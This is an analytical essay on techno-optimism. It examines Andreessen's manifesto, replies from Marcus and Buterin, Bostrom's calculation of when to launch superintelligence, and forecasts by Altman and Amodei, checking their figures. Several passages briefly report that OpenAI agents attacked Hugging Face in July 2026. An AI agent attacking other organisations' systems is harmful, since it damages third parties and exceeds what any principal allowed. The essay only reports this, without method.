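Andreessen (2023) opens *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* with "We are being lied to," a sentence that leaves out who is lying. He then lists what "we are told" about technology, for instance that it takes our jobs, increases inequality and threatens our health. Each of these claims has been true of some technologies, but by calling them all lies he avoids saying when they are true.

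The manifesto has about 5,200 words in 15 parts, according to the encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the words "we believe" occur more than a hundred times. This is the form of a religious creed, which people recite together and don't expect to prove. It lets Andreessen put tastes that nobody can refute, such as "We believe in adventure," next to economic claims that could be false, such as the claim that technology raises wages.

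Andreessen argues that societies grow or die, and that technology is the only lasting source of growth. Free markets and technology together form what he calls, borrowing from Nick Land, the "techno-capital machine", which makes goods cheaper, creates new demand and funds more technology. Unlike Land, Andreessen says that the machine "works for us". He hopes for a population of 50 billion or more. He leaves out effective accelerationism's argument from thermodynamics.

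A section headed "The Enemy" follows the creed. Andreessen writes that his enemies are "not bad people" but bad ideas, which he says have demoralised society for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". Trust and safety departments at technology companies remove scams and abuse from their services, so the list groups people who delete fraudulent advertisements with people who fear human extinction, although the two may disagree about nearly everything. He also criticises the people who hold these ideas, saying that they suffer from resentment and rage, and he likens slowing AI to murder.

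The Manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints of techno-optimism" in place of references. They include the effective accelerationists Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, economists such as Friedrich Hayek and William Nordhaus, and John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand. The list also includes the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who wrote the Futurist Manifesto of 1909 and later supported Fascism. Andreessen paraphrases Marinetti's demand that poetry be a violent assault on unknown forces, but replaces poetry with technology and credits only "a manifesto of a different time and place".

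The Manifesto contains all the elements of a frame as Entman defines it. The problem is stagnation, the cause is a campaign of demoralisation, the moral judgement is that slowing progress kills people, and the remedy is to build. The press mostly noticed the anger. Fortune (2023) described both of Andreessen's texts as largely about "bashing" his ideological opponents, and Roberts (2023), an editor at the same magazine, found the Manifesto more notable for its style than its substance.

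### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, replied that he is a techno-optimist too. He objected that Andreessen says he believes in "testing ideas empirically" but cites no empirical study. This is nearly right, since Andreessen reports only one result, from Nordhaus, and doesn't say where to find it.

Marcus's main complaint is that the Manifesto records technology's successes and omits its failures. It doesn't mention Chernobyl or thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. It also leaves out the danger of nuclear war, although it quotes an official who in 1953 praised atomic weapons as a "shield against the barbarians". Andreessen's June essay had relied on an archive of past panics about new technology, and Jacobs had made the related point that collecting only mistaken warnings makes every warning look mistaken.

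The best example in Marcus's reply is aviation. Flying is extremely safe, and he gives some of the credit to rules on airworthiness. Passengers would fly much less if they thought planes were dangerous, so safety rules can help an industry grow. Andreessen could answer that nuclear power shows the opposite, since he blames excessive caution for stopping a clean source of energy. Both examples are fair, and they show that the effect of regulation depends on the rules, so a legislator can't decide what to do about AI from a general belief for or against precaution.

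### Who gains from an invention

Andreessen writes that, according to Nordhaus, the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its economic value and the other 98 per cent goes to society. He concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic".

Nordhaus published the estimate in 2004, in a paper called "Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy". He measured the profit that companies earn from innovation, beyond the normal return on their capital, in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. He compared productivity growth with profits across the economy, rather than following individual inventions, and estimated that innovators at first keep about 7 per cent of the gain and that their share then shrinks by about a fifth each year as competitors catch up. If an invention saves society $100 every year, the inventor keeps $7 in the first year,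 $5.60 in the second and less than a dollar in the tenth, while customers go on saving. Over the whole life of an innovation, the inventor's share comes to about 2.2 per cent.

This result supports Andreessen's general point that inventors' profits are a small part of what inventions are worth, but it doesn't support his word "inherently". The figure is an average for a period that ended before today's largest internet companies existed, and it depends on competitors catching up. A company with a lasting lead in AI could keep much more of the value it creates.

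The calculation also leaves out harm. A factory that makes cheaper paint raises measured productivity by just as much if it poisons a river in the process. The estimate doesn't show who receives the other 98 per cent, which could go mostly to rich customers or to other companies. If AI were worth $50 trillion, innovators' 2 per cent share would be $1 trillion, which is enough to make companies race.

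Economists usually see results like this one as a reason for governments to fund more research, because inventors who receive so little of the value they create will invest too little in it. Andreessen accepts public spending on basic research, but he doesn't mention that the statistic he cites is also an argument for it.

### Comparative advantage and wages

The Manifesto also claims that comparative advantage in a properly free market "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Comparative advantage is the economist David Ricardo's idea that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying some things from others, because an hour spent on one task can't be spent on another.

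Suppose an AI system and a human translator can both translate pages and draft reports, and the AI is far better at both:

| | Pages translated in an hour | Reports drafted in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 200 | 400 |
| Translator | 2 | 1 |

The AI gives up two reports for each page it translates, while the translator gives up only half a report. She therefore has a comparative advantage in translation. If she spends an hour translating two pages and trades each for one report, she gets two reports instead of the one she could have drafted. The AI's owner also gains, because the AI would have had to give up four reports to translate those two pages. Ricardo was right about this, and the result holds however good the AI becomes.

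Now suppose that anyone can rent the AI for $100 an hour. It can then translate a page for 50 cents and draft a report for 25 cents. No customer will pay the translator more than 50 cents a page, so she earns at most $1 an hour. That is four times what she could earn from reports, but she can't live on it. If she charged $10 a page before the AI arrived, her income has fallen from $20 an hour to $1. The gains from trading with the AI's owner are real, but they are measured against working alone beside the AI, not against her life before it arrived.

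The theory doesn't guarantee employment either, because its textbook version starts by assuming that everyone who wants work has it. A translator who would earn $8 for an eight-hour day might reasonably stop translating.

The translator would be much better off if computing power were scarce. If companies had uses for AI valuable enough to push its price to $4,000 an hour, translating a page by machine would cost $20, and she could earn up to $40 an hour. The strongest argument that wages will stay high is that people will always find more work for AI than there are chips to do it. But Andreessen wants to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", or so cheap that nobody would bother to measure its use. As the price of AI fell toward that level, people would be paid less for any work it could do.

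Andreessen would answer that prices would fall along with wages, since he expects all physical goods to become as cheap as pencils. If the translator's food and rent cost $3 a day, she could live well on $8. Food and clothes may become that cheap, but it is harder to see how land would, because AI can't make more of it and data centre operators would be bidding for electricity and building sites. If wages fell faster than prices, governments could tax the owners of the machines and pay everyone an income. He doesn't object to a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, but he rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals".

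Andreessen's best evidence is historical. Machines have been replacing human labour for 300 years, and in 2019 the world had more jobs and higher wages than ever. When machines took over people's tasks, those people, or at least their children, mostly found other work that machines couldn't do. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of mass unemployment. Whether the pattern continues depends on how much work would remain that machines can't do, and the history of machines that could do only some tasks doesn't show how much that would be.

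### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder". The first claim is worth checking with a calculation. The second is much stronger, since murder normally requires an intention to kill, and a legislator who votes for a year of safety tests has no such intention.

Suppose that AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, and that a delay of one year would postpone this benefit by a year. The delay costs 6 million lives. Suppose also that it lowers the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people now alive. The delay breaks even when the expected number of lives it saves equals the number it costs:

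reduction in extinction risk = 6 million / 8 billion = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points

Someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent should therefore accept the delay if it lowers the risk to 9.925 per cent or less. The delay is worth it if a year of safety research removes a hundredth of that risk, or 0.1 percentage points, but not if it removes only a thousandth. On this measure, a year's delay is never worth it for someone who puts the whole risk below 0.075 per cent.

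Andreessen thinks the risk is a superstition, so in his view the delay causes 6 million deaths and has no benefit. His conclusion follows from his premise, but the two sides disagree about the premise. His accusation also applies to companies that rush. If 6 million expected deaths make cautious people murderers, then a company whose haste adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction is responsible for 8 million expected deaths.

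The break-even point moves with the number of deaths AI would prevent:

| Deaths prevented each year | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|
| 600,000 | 0.0075 percentage points |
| 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| 62 million (roughly all deaths) | 0.78 percentage points |

Other assumptions matter as much. Many of the people better medicine saves are old. If each of them gained 10 years, and the average person alive today has 40 left, then counting years of life instead of lives would lower the figure from 0.075 to about 0.019. Counting people not yet born would lower it much further, since extinction would prevent all their lives. Delay also does less harm if hospitals can keep using existing AI while companies wait to train the next model.

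Andreessen's argument is stronger if a pause in one country would let a less careful rival take the lead. The delay might then raise the risk of extinction and also lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Supporters of a delay and opponents who call it murder therefore both have to establish whether it would make AI safer.

### Bostrom's calculation

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the extinction warning widely known, works through a more elaborate version of the problem in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he writes that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies too. Like the calculation above, his includes only people alive now.

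He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer expected life when

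(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

An average can also hide who is harmed. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that killed 97 per cent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would call it a success.

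People could also wait while researchers make AI safer, although some of them would die in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best wait is

best wait = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

where p is the risk of extinction if the launch happened today, r is the rate at which safety research lowers it, and m and n are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

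| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| A tenth | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Half | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| Nine tenths | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When research makes no progress, waiting leads to more deaths and has no benefit. When progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. Long waits make sense only when progress is between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

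The short waits depend heavily on one simplification. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year. In a population of 8 billion, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. The real rate is lower because most people are still too young to be near death. With the real rate in the formula, the best wait for someone who puts the initial risk at 20 per cent and expects it to fall by a tenth each year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is probably too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. But the model is a weak reason to hurry, since its result changes from months to a decade depending on how it treats ageing.

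The results also depend on how much people value the distant future. If the risk is 50 per cent and there is no safety progress, discounting later years by 3 per cent a year changes the advice from launching at once to never launching, because most of the 1,400 years then count for almost nothing.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after someone has a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers could then test the system itself. He thinks a pause of months or a few years would help most at that stage, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He says that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

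In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of choosing to publish the half of the problem that favours speed and leaving the interests of future generations for later work. He also thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life, and that a calculation which ignores their refusal is paternalistic. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone launches a superintelligence.

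Haggstrom's demand resembles the "strong public buy-in" that the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence required, and it is a good answer to anyone who would launch superintelligence based on an equation. But waiting also affects people who haven't agreed to it. Bostrom observes that the old and the sick have the least to lose from an early launch and the least time to wait, so a vote to delay would seriously harm people who may not live until the next vote.

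### Buterin and d/acc

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) six weeks after the Manifesto. Fortune (2023) describes it as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen. Buterin accepts much of what Andreessen says, and in one section title he calls technology "amazing" and writes that there are "very high costs to delaying it". In the next section he makes an exception for AI, which he considers fundamentally different from other technologies and worth unusual care. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that there would be no second try is one reason for such care.

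Buterin also criticizes both sides of the argument for proposing to concentrate power. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him as saying that there are too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it wisely. A world authority that licensed every large computer would be one such group, and a company that raced ahead to build a benevolent superintelligence would be another. Andreessen also opposes central power, but mostly when governments hold it. He trusts markets to prevent monopolies, while Buterin is less trusting of companies.

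Buterin's alternative is d/acc, where the d stands for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. It means speeding up some technologies in preference to others, based on whether they make it easier to defend or to attack. He thinks people who can protect themselves can live freely, while those who are easy to attack tend to accept harsh rulers. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he contrasted an island that lives by trade with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. Britain is an exception to this pattern, as a well-defended island that conquered much of the world.

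In his essay, Buterin sorts defences by what they protect: physical things, human bodies, computers and information. The *d/acc closing panel* (2024) at Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers, listed more fields, including decentralised AI and longevity research. Longevity research is hard to describe as a defence except against ageing, so the category was already becoming looser.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praises Buterin's essay for combining many ideas that people often think are in tension. This is its main persuasive achievement, because it lets people who fear extinction share its view without becoming enemies of technology, and it doesn't make accelerationists feel accused of recklessness. The essay also shifts the debate from whether to go faster or slower to what to build first.

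The usual objection is that the same technology often serves both defence and attack. These examples show how:

| Field | Defensive use | Use in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Designing a vaccine against a new virus | Learning which changes would let a virus escape the vaccine |
| Computer security | Finding flaws so that owners can repair them | Finding the same flaws in someone else's system |
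| Public information | Letting readers label false posts | Organising a group to label true posts as false |
| Physical resilience | Building shelters and local power supplies | Starting a war with less fear of retaliation |
| Decentralised AI | Preventing any one company from controlling AI | Giving criminals a model that nobody can withdraw |

The distinction still has some use, though the objection is serious. An air filter that removes viruses from a classroom is almost no help to an attacker. For other technologies, the effect depends on who gets them first. A program that finds software flaws will mostly do good if the owners of hospitals and power stations have it for six months before anyone else does. That head start requires secrecy and some authority to decide who counts as a defender. Both are hard for Buterin to accept because he distrusts small groups with opaque power.

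D/acc is harder to apply to general-purpose AI. A company can decide to develop air filters and not viruses, but it can't easily train a model that can answer questions about vaccines but not about the diseases they prevent. Better defences would make the world safer whatever happens, but people would still have to decide whether to train the next, more powerful model.

Buterin has partly acknowledged this. In *Vitalik's new article*, Buterin (2025) reviewed the first year of d/acc and again defined it as decentralised, democratic and differential. He also considered making developers and users legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved too weak, he would prefer a "soft pause", in which international bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two. A pause would answer the question that defensive technology leaves open, but it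 would also give a few officials exceptional power over everyone's computers. So although Buterin dislikes central control, he would accept some of it if the alternative looked dangerous enough.

### Later efforts

Supporters of d/acc have mostly tried to put it into practice by funding it. A start-up programme advertised during Buterin's interview with 80,000 Hours offered founders 12 weeks of living expenses to work on defensive technology, in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in their companies. Such a programme needs no regulator and fits Buterin's principles well, but it is very small compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable.

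Andreessen's firm, a16z, was still promoting his 2023 arguments in 2026. On 1 January it reissued a conversation from October 2023 in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the Manifesto, and presented the text as a challenge to "the prevailing pessimistic narrative around technology". That year it also re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), whose description says that open markets rather than regulation should shape AI and that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced. Both recordings reappeared before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The firm now also spends money on election campaigns.

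## What AI company leaders promise

AI company leaders have been more specific than Andreessen, who argued for technology in general and rarely said when its benefits would arrive. Between September 2024 and July 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all published essays about what they expected AI to do for humanity, and several of their forecasts included dates.

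### The promises in order

Altman (2021), in *Moore's Law for Everything*, predicted that programs "that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and work on assembly lines within ten. He expected them to do almost everything later, and the price of many kinds of labour to fall towards zero. He warned that most people would end up worse off unless governments changed their policies.

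Altman was more cheerful in "The Intelligence Age", posted in September 2024. He expected "massive prosperity", and thought that fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering "all of physics" would eventually become commonplace, in a passage that Siegler quotes. Morris (2024) reported hisPrediction that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Two thousand days after the essay is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. Altman added that it might take longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*, so his forecast would be hard to disprove. His main evidence was that "deep learning works". Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) replied that AI still made things up, behaved unpredictably and cost a lot to run.

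In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman wrote that 2025 had brought agents capable of "real cognitive work", that 2026 would probably bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. The singularity is the point at which machines surpass people and progress becomes too fast to foresee. According to Fortune (2026), the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise the term in a 2005 book, in which he expected human-level AI around 2029.

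Altman's forecast relies on several feedback loops. AI helps researchers build better AI, the money it earns pays for more data centres, and robots eventually build more robots. Once machines also build the data centres, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity. He puts an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would power about 20,000 queries. But an agent that works for hours uses far more electricity than a single query, and for now the chips are an additional cost.

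In his essay *Personal Superintelligence*, published by Meta on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg promises everyone an AI that knows them well and helps them achieve their own goals. He claims that others in the industry want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output". He says superintelligence is "in sight" but gives no date. He also expects people's main computers to be devices that see and hear what their owners do, such as glasses of the kind Meta sells.

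Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have made their promises mostly in interviews and on stage. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that it might be possible to end disease within a decade or so, and he often speaks of "radical abundance". Musk predicted in November 2025 that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years.

The promises of late 2026 came with more conditions. Anthropic's IPO prospectus, published in October, mentions both AI helping to cure major diseases such as cancer and the danger of new bioweapons, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. On 30 November OpenAI published "People must remain in control of the future". According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company still considers it imperative to build smarter AI, for science and medicine among other things,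 but now wants limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people.

### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

Amodei is the only one of these leaders who gives a detailed argument for his promise. His *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, describes what he calls "powerful AI". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could do anything a person can do through a computer, and could work alone on a task for weeks. It would have no body but could direct laboratory robots or human assistants. Its owner could run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

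He rejects the idea that such a country would transform the world in days, and also the idea that it would make little difference. He borrows a concept from economics, the marginal return, which is how much you gain by adding one more unit of something. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Similarly, more intelligence helps only until something else runs short, and Amodei lists five things that could:

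| What limits intelligence | Amodei's example | A possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Experiments in a dish that replace those on animals |
| Missing data | Physicists have many theories about particles and few measurements to test them | Building a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Very little |
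| People and the law | Rules on clinical trials, habits, governments | Better-run trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| The laws of physics | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

He expects these limits to hold back a country of geniuses severely at first, and less as it finds ways round them.

### From ten times the discoveries to a century in a decade

Amodei worked in biology before he worked on AI. He guesses that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a very small number of discoveries, about one a year. These are mainly tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines.

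He then argues that brilliant researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make several, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Many also began as small, neglected projects, so a lack of money had not held them back. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, millions of AI biologists could pursue them at the same time.

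If discoveries came ten times as fast, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold increase, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

He also has to explain how the treatments would get through clinical trials, which can take many years. He argues that trials are slow mostly because the average new drug barely works, so researchers need large studies to detect any benefit. Covid vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. He thinks a year per drug is feasible.

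Among other things, he expects AI to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer by 95 per cent or more, cure most mental illness and extend the human lifespan to 150 years.

### What biologists can object

Amodei reports that many biologists think AI can analyse data but can't produce more or better data, so poor measurements will still lead to poor conclusions. He replies that they are imagining a statistics program, while he means a virtual biologist that designs and runs experiments. This is a good answer, but it makes his argument depend on how quickly those experiments produce results. Pinker raised the same difficulty against Alexander.

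How soon AI helps patients depends heavily on the delay between starting a project and having a treatment. Suppose, as a simple model, that AI lets biologists start ten times as many projects, and that each takes a fixed time to become a treatment. New treatments keep arriving at the old rate until the first of the additional projects finishes, and then arrive ten times as fast.

| Time from idea to treatment | Years' worth of progress after 5 years | After 10 years |
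|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 41 | 91 |
| 3 years | 23 | 73 |
| 6 years | 5 | 46 |
| 9 years | 5 | 19 |

Amodei's forecast is roughly right with the one-year delay he assumes. If the delay is six years, the forecast fails in the first five years however clever the AI is, because none of its projects will have finished. New drugs now commonly take ten years or more. If one discovery has to work before researchers can start on the next, they face the delay twice.

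Amodei is right that better drugs need smaller trials. As a rule of thumb, a trial that compares two groups needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's benefit in standard deviations, a measure of how much patients normally differ from one another. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs about 25.

But researchers also have to find out whether the drug is safe, and a large benefit doesn't make that easier. If a drug kills one patient in a thousand, they must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one such death. A smaller trial also doesn't necessarily finish sooner. The Covid trials were quick partly because the virus was infecting so many people that a difference between the groups appeared within months. A drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease has to be given to healthy people,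 who may not fall ill for years.

Ageing is the hardest case, because a trial could take decades. Amodei hopes for biomarkers, measurements such as a blood test that would show early whether a treatment was slowing ageing. He acknowledges that a drug might improve the measurement without helping the patient. This happened in the 1980s, when doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death, until a trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die.

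Two of his forecasts also rest on trends that don't support them well. He writes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, they would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100. A fall of 95 per cent would take about 148 years, so compressing a century of progress into a decade wouldn't be enough. Part of the past decline came from people giving up smoking, which AI biologists can't speed up.

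Amodei calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. That trend is almost no evidence that 150 is possible. He admits that most of the gain came from preventing early deaths and that slowing ageing would need different methods. If half the people in a country die at 5 and the other half at 75, life expectancy is 40. If doctors save all the children so that they also live to 75, life expectancy rises to 75, although nobody lives longer than the oldest people did before. Amodei has better evidence in drugs that lengthen the lives of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, though many treatments that work in rodents fail in people.

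These objections cast more doubt on the predicted dates than on whether AI would speed up progress. A country of geniuses would probably find many treatments that people have missed, and 46 years of progress in ten would still be extraordinary.

### What economists can object

Amodei names the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised the concern that social factors will limit what AI can add, though he doubts they fully hold that view. Altman has since provided some evidence for this concern. In an August 2026 interview, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) ("Sam Altman's latest interview") summarises in Chinese, he said that after GPT-4 came out in 2023 he had expected AI to reshape the software industry quickly. He admitted that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. As an example, he said he still clicks through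 his email and keeps a to-do list by hand, although his company makes an agent that could help.

Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo goes further, saying that AI has brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). Even if he is right about profits, competition may be passing the benefits on to customers, as Nordhaus found with earlier inventions. Slok is also describing today's AI, while Amodei's forecast is about much more capable AI.

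Amodei is less confident about poverty than about medicine, because economies depend on institutions and corruption as well as on invention. His "dream scenario", which he says won't happen by default, is growth of 20 per cent a year in developing countries. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person is about $2,000, to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, $2,000 grows to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, so only the ten-year figure is close to China's level. If the 20 per cent refers to the whole economy and the population grows by 2.5 per cent a year, the ten-year figure is about $9,700. The best precedent he cites is the fastest-growing East Asian economies, which grew by about 10 per cent a year, half the rate he hopes for.

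He expects comparative advantage to keep people employed for a while, perhaps even after powerful AI arrives. But unlike Andreessen, he thinks AI will in the long run become so cheap and capable that "this will no longer apply", and that society will need a way to share income other than wages.

### The forecasts so far

By the end of November 2026, few of the forecasts that gave a date had reached it, and the evidence for some of the apparent successes came mainly from companies.

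| Forecast | Date given | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman (2021): programs read legal documents and give medical advice | By March 2026 | Confirmed. Chatbots do both, though they make mistakes. |
| Altman (2025): agents do real cognitive work | 2025 | Confirmed for software. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 showed that agents can carry out skilled work unaided. |
| Altman (2025): AI figures out novel insights | 2026 | Company claim. A lecture on OpenAI's website credits AI systems with finding critical flaws in core internet software. |
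| Amodei (2024): powerful AI | "As early as 2026" | Not established. Agents meet parts of his definition, but nobody has shown that a system meets all of it. |
| Altman (2025): robots do real-world tasks | 2027 | Not yet due. |
| Altman (2024): superintelligence | "A few thousand days" | Not yet due. OpenAI still writes about it as something to be built. |
| Amodei (2024): 50 to 100 years of biology | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | The period may not have begun. |
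| Altman (2025): abundant intelligence and energy | The 2030s | Not yet due. |

The lecture in the third row is OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, whose author says it doesn't necessarily represent the company's views. Finding an unknown flaw in software is a discovery that programmers can check. But Altman's wording is loose enough to cover anything from a new chess opening to a new law of physics. His forecast about robots is also loose, since factory robots have done real-world tasks for decades.

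Amodei's main forecast is that biology will make a century of progress within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving, so it can't be proved wrong until people agree that powerful AI exists. If it had arrived in 2026, that progress would be due between 2031 and 2036. If it arrives in 2040, he will have been wrong about the likely date but could still be right about the biology. His forecast that human lifespan will double will take even longer to check, and he notes that people might not know within ten years that they had doubled it.

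### How the leaders persuade

Amodei begins modestly, explaining that he has avoided writing about AI's benefits because company leaders who do so sound like propagandists, and because too much "talking your book", meaning promoting your own investments, is bad for the soul. He also dislikes leaders who talk like prophets. He predicts the defeat of most diseases, but says that everything he predicts "could very easily be wrong". This caution is probably sincere, and it makes him sound like a careful scientist, but it doesn't make his predictions any more likely to be right. His list of limits is a better reason to trust his argument, because readers can check the limits one at a time.

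In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman makes the future sound familiar. He writes that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, before suggesting that they may begin to colonise space by 2035. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a sympathetic commentary, calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" and points out that the persuasion begins with the word "gentle" in the title. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanks him for publishing his thoughts but objects that he is telling people everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of his statements resemble "pitches", and that the essay treats AI as "all upside". The second criticism is unfair, because he mentions the loss of "whole classes of jobs" and makes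 solving alignment the first step of his plan. But he doesn't explain how anyone would solve it, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that step will fail.

His main reassurance is that progress follows "one smooth curve", which looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve does look like that from every point on it, but its smoothness doesn't ensure that people can cope with the change. If the amount of change doubles each year, from 1 unit to 2, 4, 8 and so on, each year brings more change than all the previous years combined, and people could still reach a year that they can't cope with.

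AI company leaders also often describe AI as *inevitable*. Altman called the AI revolution "unstoppable" in 2021, and wrote at the start of his 2025 essay that "the takeoff has started". In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, he said he was thinking for the first time in more than a decade about "the next thing" after superintelligent AI, Fortune reported. Amodei also considers the basic development of AI inevitable. If they are right, the only sensible question is how to prepare. But OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, so it evidently thinks it can choose not to build it.

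Some company leaders make the benefits of AI feel personal by talking about illness and family. Amodei hopes that his friends' children will grow up to think of disease as people now think of scurvy. He told the newsletter Big Technology in 2025 that his father had died of an illness that doctors learned to cure in most cases a few years later. A story like this shows why delay matters, and it is hard to argue against without seeming heartless. But it can't show whether going faster would save more people than it endangered, and a parent who fears an AI disaster can also appeal to their children's future. Zuckerberg makes smaller, more intimate promises, such as AI that would help you "be a better friend".

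### Who would share in it

A country can have an abundance of something that many of its people can't afford. In 2021 Altman proposed addressing this with annual taxes of 2.5 per cent on the value of large companies, payable in shares, and on privately held land, with the proceeds going to every adult citizen. In 2024 he put more weight on supply, and warned that without enough chips and energy AI would become mostly a tool for rich people. Siegler thought it was obviously self-serving to argue this just before a meeting of the UN General Assembly, but considered it better than the European Union's approach. In 2025 Altman wanted superintelligence to be cheap and widely available, but said about income only that a richer world could consider "new policy ideas".

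Cheap access to AI doesn't replace a wage. A bookkeeper who loses her job to an AI system may be able to use the same system for free, but so can anyone who might have hired her. Zuckerberg's promise has the same problem. He rejects a future in which people live on a dole, but he doesn't say what they would live on if employers no longer needed them.

Amodei gives the most detail about health. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's medical benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI did little for the developing world. He raises possibilities for income, including a universal basic income and an economy in which AI systems hand out resources, but admits that he has no clear answer. Anthropic's prospectus commits $200 million to working with governments on the economic effects of AI, according to the Hindustan Times'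 *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. This commitment isn't a plan for distributing wealth, though it would pay for a great deal of research.

*The Silent Consensus* says that the technology industry has many positive visions of machines but none of institutions. It describes an economy in which companies remove people from decisions because people slow them down. It says a few people might then hold extraordinary wealth while the rest lose their power, or everyone might lose power.

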